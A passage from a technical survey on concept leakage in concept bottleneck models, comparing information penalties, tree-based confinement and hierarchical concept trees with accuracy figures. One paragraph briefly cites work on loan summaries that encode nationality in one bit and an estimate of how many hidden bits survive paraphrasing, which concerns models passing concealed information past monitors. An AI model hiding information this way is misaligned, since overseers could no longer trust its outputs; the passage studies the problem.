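Leakage between concepts also fell. On the birds, the soft joint model's Oracle Impurity Score dropped from 4.69 to about 2.0 with the penalty. The score of the independent hard model, whose training encouraged leakage less, changed from 3.77 to between 3.58 and 3.69, well within the variation between runs. Removing the most predictive half of the concepts raised the soft model's score to 16.3 without the penalty and 13.3 with it, so missing concepts mattered much more than the penalty did. The score compares concepts only with one another, so it would not detect a code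 that reveals only the label.

These improvements probably did not come from limiting the number of bits. Galliamov and colleagues estimated that ordinary concept models passed less information from the picture than the penalised versions, yet the ordinary models leaked more. This may be because, as they suggest, ordinary models compress too much and discard useful features, while the penalised ones keep what predicts the label. The version with no explicit measure of I(X;Ĉ) also did about as well as the one that estimated it, and tests of six values of β were inconclusive.

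This method encourages useful concepts and often improves accuracy, but it offers little guarantee against leakage because its penalty sets no upper bound on I(X;Ĉ) and does not separately bound the leaked part.

### Confining leakage to part of a tree

Another approach allows some leakage but restricts where it can affect a prediction. Ragkousis and Parbhoo, whose decision trees measure leakage, also use the trees to classify. Their method adds a smaller tree at the end of a branch of the hard tree when the soft values of concepts already on that branch can split its final group further. It leaves every other branch unchanged.

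In the bird model, for example, the hard concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The added tree split them by whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was above 70%, which was more often true of the red-headed species. A reader can see that this split depends on the model's confidence and choose to stop at the hard tree.

The method extended three of 15 branches on images of the digits 6, 8 and 9, which were described by their length, thickness and width. In one of these branches, a soft value for "large length" provided 0.23 bits and raised accuracy from 45% to 58%. When the soft values came from a jointly trained model, the same branch gained 0.97 bits and reached 81%. Joint training also led the method to extend six branches instead of three.

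The tree's structure guarantees that the label predictor uses soft values only through visible splits added to a branch's hard questions, and that each yes-or-no split adds at most one bit. It does not show what a soft value means. The restriction can also greatly reduce accuracy. With 45 bird concepts, the hard tree scored 46.5% and the extended tree 47.4%, while a tree that could use soft values everywhere scored 55.6% and an ordinary network scored 84.4%.

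Wang and Paschke use a tree of classes to limit which concepts can affect each decision. Their model might first decide between animals and vehicles, then between kinds of animal, with a separate set of concepts at each step. The concept "side doors" may help identify a vehicle but isn't used in later choices between animals. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path.

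Dividing the concepts makes random ones less useful. With 64 random phrases on CIFAR-10, the tree reached 76% accuracy, while an undivided model, which could use all 64 at once, reached 90%. But this protection weakens as designers add concepts. With 512 random phrases, the tree reached 90.4%, about two points below the undivided model.

With meaningful concepts, the tree lost little accuracy compared with other CLIP models. On CIFAR-10, it scored 91.6% using an average of 7 concepts per class, while two undivided models scored 90.9% and 91.2% using about 57 per class. On the bird images, it scored 65.7%, compared with 71.7% for a classifier that used the image vectors directly.

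The structure guarantees that some concepts cannot affect certain decisions, but not that the remaining concepts describe the picture. One model correctly recognised a bowling scene partly through "colored cue ball markings", which belong to billiards. Another correctly identified the clean and jerk, a weightlifting movement, with "child-sized cleaning tool" among its active concepts. The word "clean" may have connected the phrase to the class.

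### Why the number of bits does not settle the meaning

Renaming a variable's values does not change its mutual information with other variables. Eight concepts that describe a bird's visible features can contain the same 7.64 bits as eight that encode an arbitrary species number. A limit on bits would then allow or exclude both sets, although only the first explains anything.

A message's size is also a poor guide to its importance. In Anwar and colleagues' loan summaries, an applicant's nationality took one bit to encode but determined every outcome. One bit is less than the 3 bits per kilobyte that Roger and Greenblatt estimated could survive paraphrasing.

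Almudévar and colleagues' penalty comes closer to limiting meaning because it compares each value with an annotation, but its protection depends on what the annotation records. Suppose a bird's legs are hidden behind a branch, and a network recognises the species from the rest of the bird and outputs the leg colour annotated for that species. The value contains no information beyond the annotation, so the leaked information I(Z_j;X|C_j) is zero.
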